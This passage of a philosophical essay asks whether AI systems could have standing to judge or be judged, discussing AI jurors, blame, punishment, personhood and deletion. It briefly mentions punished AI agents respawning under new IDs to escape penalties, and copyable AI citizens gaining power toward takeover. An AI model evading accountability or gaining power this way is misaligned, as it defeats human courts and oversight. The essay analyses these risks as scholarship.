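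The trial shows even less about standing. Colleen Malley, the student defending Justus, asked Kennedy to dismiss the case, arguing that the Constitution guarantees an "impartial and human jury". Kennedy refused, relying on a fictional AI Criminal Justice Act of 2035. The Sixth Amendment requires an impartial jury but doesn't specify a human one, which nobody had any reason to do in 1791. The acquittal made Malley's objection less pressing, because the jurors condemned nobody. If they had convicted Justus after equally careful reasoning, he could still have challenged their standing to condemn him.

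ChatGPT's change of position is more relevant. Duff requires those who call a defendant to account to be open to persuasion, and the models at least behaved as if they were. Eisha Jain, a law professor who discussed the trial afterwards, thought they lacked the experience of real jurors, who compare a case with their own lives and remember how they made judgments at 15. She also doubted that a model would ask why this was a criminal case at all. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that the models' answers were undecided, with a reported confidence of about 0.55, although someone who is only 55 per cent sure of guilt should vote to acquit. A better model could avoid that mistake, but Kotzen's larger doubt was whether such systems represent the world at all. If they don't, they cannot judge that anyone did wrong, and so cannot condemn.

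Kennedy thinks AI should not serve on criminal juries, because people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he also wondered whether ten years of relying on AI for medical advice and companionship might change what people want. A reason for excluding AI that didn't depend on public opinion would be better, but it would have to show that nobody could judge an AI in turn, by blaming or punishing it.

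### Blaming a machine

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They have in mind systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which act on something like beliefs and goals. They ask what blame does for people and whether it could still do this when aimed at a machine, leaving aside whether the machine deserves it.

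Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who blames the car protests against how it treats people, shows bystanders what she cares about, and perhaps starts a conversation about how cars ought to drive. If she stops trusting such cars, she changes her relationship with them, as people do with a company that has let them down. If the car can learn from her reaction, blame may also improve its driving. Altehenger and Menges think retribution is the only purpose that blaming the car does not serve, because blame probably does not harm the car, and they see no value in harming wrongdoers anyway.

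Most of these benefits do not depend on the car noticing that anyone has blamed it. Altehenger and Menges compare blaming the car to blaming the dead, since people still condemn American slaveholders and German Nazis who will never hear about it. The comparison is convincing, but it limits how far their argument can support counting an AI judge as a fellow member. Nobody can call a dead slaveholder to account, so if blaming a machine is like blaming the dead, the burglar could blame an AI judge for a careless verdict but would get no answer.

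A machine that could discuss its own conduct would be different. Altehenger and Menges doubted that ChatGPT could do this, because it could not explain how it reached its decisions and it was unclear whether anyone could forgive it. The AI jurors in North Carolina did give reasons, and one responded to the others' reasons. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the same is true of people. Forgiveness is harder to make sense of if the machine would be no worse off without it.

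Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) go further in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, arguing that some AI systems can deserve a kind of blame because their conduct can show a lack of good will. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would delay him and nobody is watching. They think a machine's behaviour can express a similar indifference. But they add that being blameworthy in this sense does not mean deserving punishment or owing anyone an explanation. An AI judge could therefore be blameworthy without being answerable to the burglar.

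*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that some robots could belong to the moral community. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts him, so he turns up the next time. Nobody can see whether he now cares about promises or only wants to avoid another quarrel. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame train people's behaviour and cannot directly improve their motives, so members need only the capacity to follow moral rules reliably. A robot with that capacity would qualify. Requiring members to act for the right reasons would exclude many people too.

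Gogoshin is probably right about much of everyday life, but people do ask about motives in a criminal trial. The burglar's guilt may depend on whether he acted because someone had threatened his daughter. Gogoshin's standard also makes it too easy for a judge to be a peer. If reliably following the rules is enough, a good judge nearly qualifies already, which leaves little difference between skill and standing. Darwall's man who never steps on anyone's feet, but denies that anyone may demand this of him, would be a full member.

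Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot be stung by condemnation, feel guilty or be forgiven, so blaming them would leave a "blame vacuum". But some people, including some who struggle with addiction or mental disorder, can't give those they have wronged what they want either. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of wrongdoers who can't, and help the people they have wronged. This would treat wrongdoers humanely, but it would not make an AI judge answerable, because the burglar would be holding the institution to account instead.

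*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also treats responsibility as a practice that serves society, but concludes that only humans should count as moral agents. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent helps its developers avoid responsibility. Altehenger and Menges agree that this is a danger, but reply that people can blame the company as well, and that sometimes no human is at fault. The danger would be serious in a court, because a government could escape responsibility for a wrongful conviction by blaming its AI judge. That is a good reason not to pretend that a machine is responsible, but it doesn't show that no machine could be responsible.

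### Two years for a machine

Suppose an AI judge breaks into a bank's computers, which is about the closest it can come to burglary. A court gives it two years, the same sentence as the burglar.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, describe how the law might try an AI that it recognised as a person. They don't recommend building such an AI, and they think present language models don't qualify. Their possible criteria for personhood are reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness or the capacity to feel, a strong inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. The authorities would first suspend an AI person accused of serious harm. It would then stand trial, ideally through a secure virtual environment, with a human or an AI to represent it. The penalties might include permanent alteration, loss of liberty, or deletion, which Alexander and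 Simon treat as equivalent to the death penalty.

Loss of liberty is the closest of these to the burglar's sentence, but it might harm the machine very little. If the authorities save the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, they can switch it off and later restart it where it stopped. Alexander and Simon compare this to dreamless sleep, except that people age while they sleep. Because suspension is such a small burden, it helps their case that AI rights are compatible with an off-switch, but it would also be a very light punishment. The machine would notice no gap, while the burglar would miss two years of his daughter's childhood. The machine might return to find that a newer system had taken its job, and perhaps it would mind, but the burglar may lose his job as well as the two years.

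Courts would also have to decide what to punish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that if a court punishes one AI agent's ID, a new instance can appear under another ID and commit the same crime again. Alexander and Simon recall that John Locke called "person" a forensic term, because only something that persists can answer for what it did. A language model runs as a vast number of short-lived instances. If Justus had wanted to confront the juror Claude a month after his trial, the instance that heard him would probably have stopped running, and a new one could only have read the transcript, as a stranger could. A robot that does all its thinking and remembering in one body, and that nobody can back up, could lose something permanently, and Alexander and Simon think it may also be easier to identify.

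Other proposals use penalties that don't require a body. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo and colleagues, 2025) suggests making offending AI agents "digital outlaws", unable to use the best underlying models or do business with systems that follow the rules. Permanent records showing which AI created each agent would make it hard for an outlaw to start again under a new name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that penalties could influence AI agents that feel no fear or pain, because a system with goals can be expected to avoid whatever obstructs those goals.

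Penalties like these might well work, but they would not make a machine the burglar's peer. Courts already convict companies, which can lose money and even cease to exist, but nobody thinks this qualifies a company to sit on the burglar's jury.

### Suffering is not enough

Adding the capacity to suffer would not make an AI a peer either. In 1386 a court at Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. The sow could suffer, but she was not a peer of the people who judged her, because she could neither make nor understand a moral demand. Alexander and Simon note that many states protect animals as sentient beings without treating them as persons. Similarly, if an AI could feel pain but not answer for its conduct, people could wrong it, but it would have no standing to condemn them.

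An AI that could suffer might also have much more to fear from punishment than a human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a digital person would be easy to "resurrect" from a saved copy, and suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently. A human prisoner's sentence ends at death at the latest, but a digital prisoner might serve ten thousand years, or many sentences at once in different copies. Its stakes would then be as hard to compare with the burglar's as those of a machine with nothing to lose.

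An AI defendant could also use the reciprocity requirement against human judges. Alexander and Simon, who trace fair procedure back to Magna Carta and its judgment by peers, propose that a board of AI persons and humans review each suspension. For criminal trials they suggest adapting existing procedures, which would presumably mean human jurors. Unlike an AI person, those jurors could not be deleted or restored from a copy. If judges must have comparable stakes, the jurors could not condemn an AI person even for murder. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to doubt that comparable stakes are necessary.

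### The wish to punish

Many people want to punish machines without settling any of this. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people, including 244 in a replication. In the main study, each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans, although participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. On average, they did not believe that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deter it from future offences, but they did think it could learn from its wrongdoing. They also opposed letting machines own property, and a machine without property would have nothing for a court to take as compensation.

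These answers are less contradictory than they look if people see punishing a machine as a way of correcting it, but participants who thought machines could reform did not want to punish them any more than the others did. Those who believed in deterrence or retribution did want to punish them more. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the payout of a computer program that had cheated them, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

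The wish to punish therefore seems a poor guide to whether something is a fellow member, though it could still cause trouble for courts. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" when the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims feeling that nobody has been punished for it. If an AI judge wrongly convicted the burglar, he might feel this way even after the court deleted the AI, especially if another copy was still hearing cases.

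### Which machines each ground excludes

*Exposure* excludes machines that have nothing to lose, or that do not persist as a single entity long enough to stand trial. It would not exclude a robot that could not be backed up, cared about its future and was subject to criminal law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept this when they say that there can be robot judges once there are robot defendants. If exposure matters only as a means to other ends, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues about role-reversibility, it might exclude no AI. Strictly requiring comparable stakes might exclude every machine, but it would also exclude a human juror with a week to live.

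To meet the *accountability* ground, a machine would have to understand a complaint about its judging, give its real reasons, and recognise and correct its mistakes. The courts would also have to keep the machine and its memory of the case available. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that models built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cannot be morally responsible, because generating text from probabilities is not the kind of agency that can bear commitments. Even if this is right, it applies only to that design. A machine that met all these conditions could answer the burglar better than an English juror, who gives no reasons.

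The *understanding* ground is harder to apply, because what it excludes may depend on what consciousness is. Alexander and Simon describe a dispute between functionalists, who think the right kind of computation would be enough for feelings, and biological naturalists, who think feelings require a living brain. If the naturalists are right, and a judge must feel, this ground excludes every digital machine, though it might still admit an artificial creature grown from living cells. If the functionalists are right, it excludes only machines without the right inner life, and perhaps those with nothing like a childhood to remember. The same dispute would matter for mercy if mercy requires compassion, although Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think nobody could automate mercy even in principle. But the psychopathic judge's past verdicts still seem valid, which suggests that understanding is not a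 condition of standing.

*Membership* excludes AI systems for now, because they are not citizens in any real sense. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but the title came without duties, so it did not make Sophia answerable. Alexander and Simon report that several American states have passed or proposed laws denying AI legal personhood. Legislatures could repeal such laws, so the laws do not exclude AI in principle.

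*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) raises a deeper objection, arguing that normative standing is a position people confer within human practices of keeping track of one another's commitments, not a capacity that a system can have or lack. If so, neither Gogoshin's test nor Alexander and Simon's criteria could show that a machine is a member. But people could then presumably confer standing on a machine. The paper denies this on the grounds that people assess what AI systems produce, while the systems do no such assessing themselves. That sounds like a missing capacity, and the jurors in North Carolina at least appeared to assess one another's arguments.

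People might also have a practical reason to refuse membership to an AI that had every relevant capacity. Courts choose jurors at random from among citizens, and a citizen that could copy itself a million times might soon fill most juries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. This would be a good reason to keep such an AI off juries, but it concerns everyone else's safety, not the AI's fitness to judge.

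Which AIs *authorship* excludes depends on what self-rule requires. If citizens only have to control the machine, authorship excludes no AI that they control. If they have to do the judging themselves, it excludes every AI that is not a citizen. On the second view, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition for admitting robot judges is too weak, because a robot could be a defendant, as a tourist can, without having any share in making the law.

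### Making a machine that can be hurt

Suppose engineers gave an AI judge a single body, a wish to go on existing and a dread of confinement, so that it would have as much to lose as the burglar. They would have made something that can suffer so that a court could threaten it, which seems perverse even if the burglar found it reassuring. A legislature can remove a human judge's immunity from prosecution without making her capable of any new kind of suffering, whereas the engineers would be creating the AI's fear of punishment as well as the threat of it.

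Shin (2026), in *Punishing Robots That Do Wrong*, discusses an argument, made mostly about military robots, that robots should not have roles that require accountability, because accountability depends on the possibility of punishment and nobody can punish a robot. Shin replies that people can and should punish robots. But where a human can do the job equally well, it is simpler to give it to the human. Ungless and colleagues report that Bryson and colleagues think the drawbacks of punishing AI outweigh the benefits. Abbott and Sarch see some benefits, such as expressing condemnation and deterring other developers, but also think the drawbacks are too great. They would instead name a person who is liable for each system's crimes.

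The charge of perversity is weaker if an AI that can suffer already exists for some other reason. If it lived and worked among people and had rights, it would be fair to expect it to obey the criminal law, and its capacity to suffer would be no reason to keep it off juries. Alexander and Simon take a similar view of AI persons in general. They say a ban on building them may be the best plan, but the law needs another in case someone builds one anyway.

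The charge also applies only if a judge must be capable of suffering. A machine could explain its verdict, listen to a complaint and correct a mistake without feeling fear. If a judge's standing comes from accountability, engineers could try to build a machine that answers for its decisions but cannot suffer. However, a machine that cannot regret a wrong may not be able to answer for it fully. Someone it wrongly convicted of burglary might receive a complete explanation and be released immediately, yet still feel that nobody had apologised.
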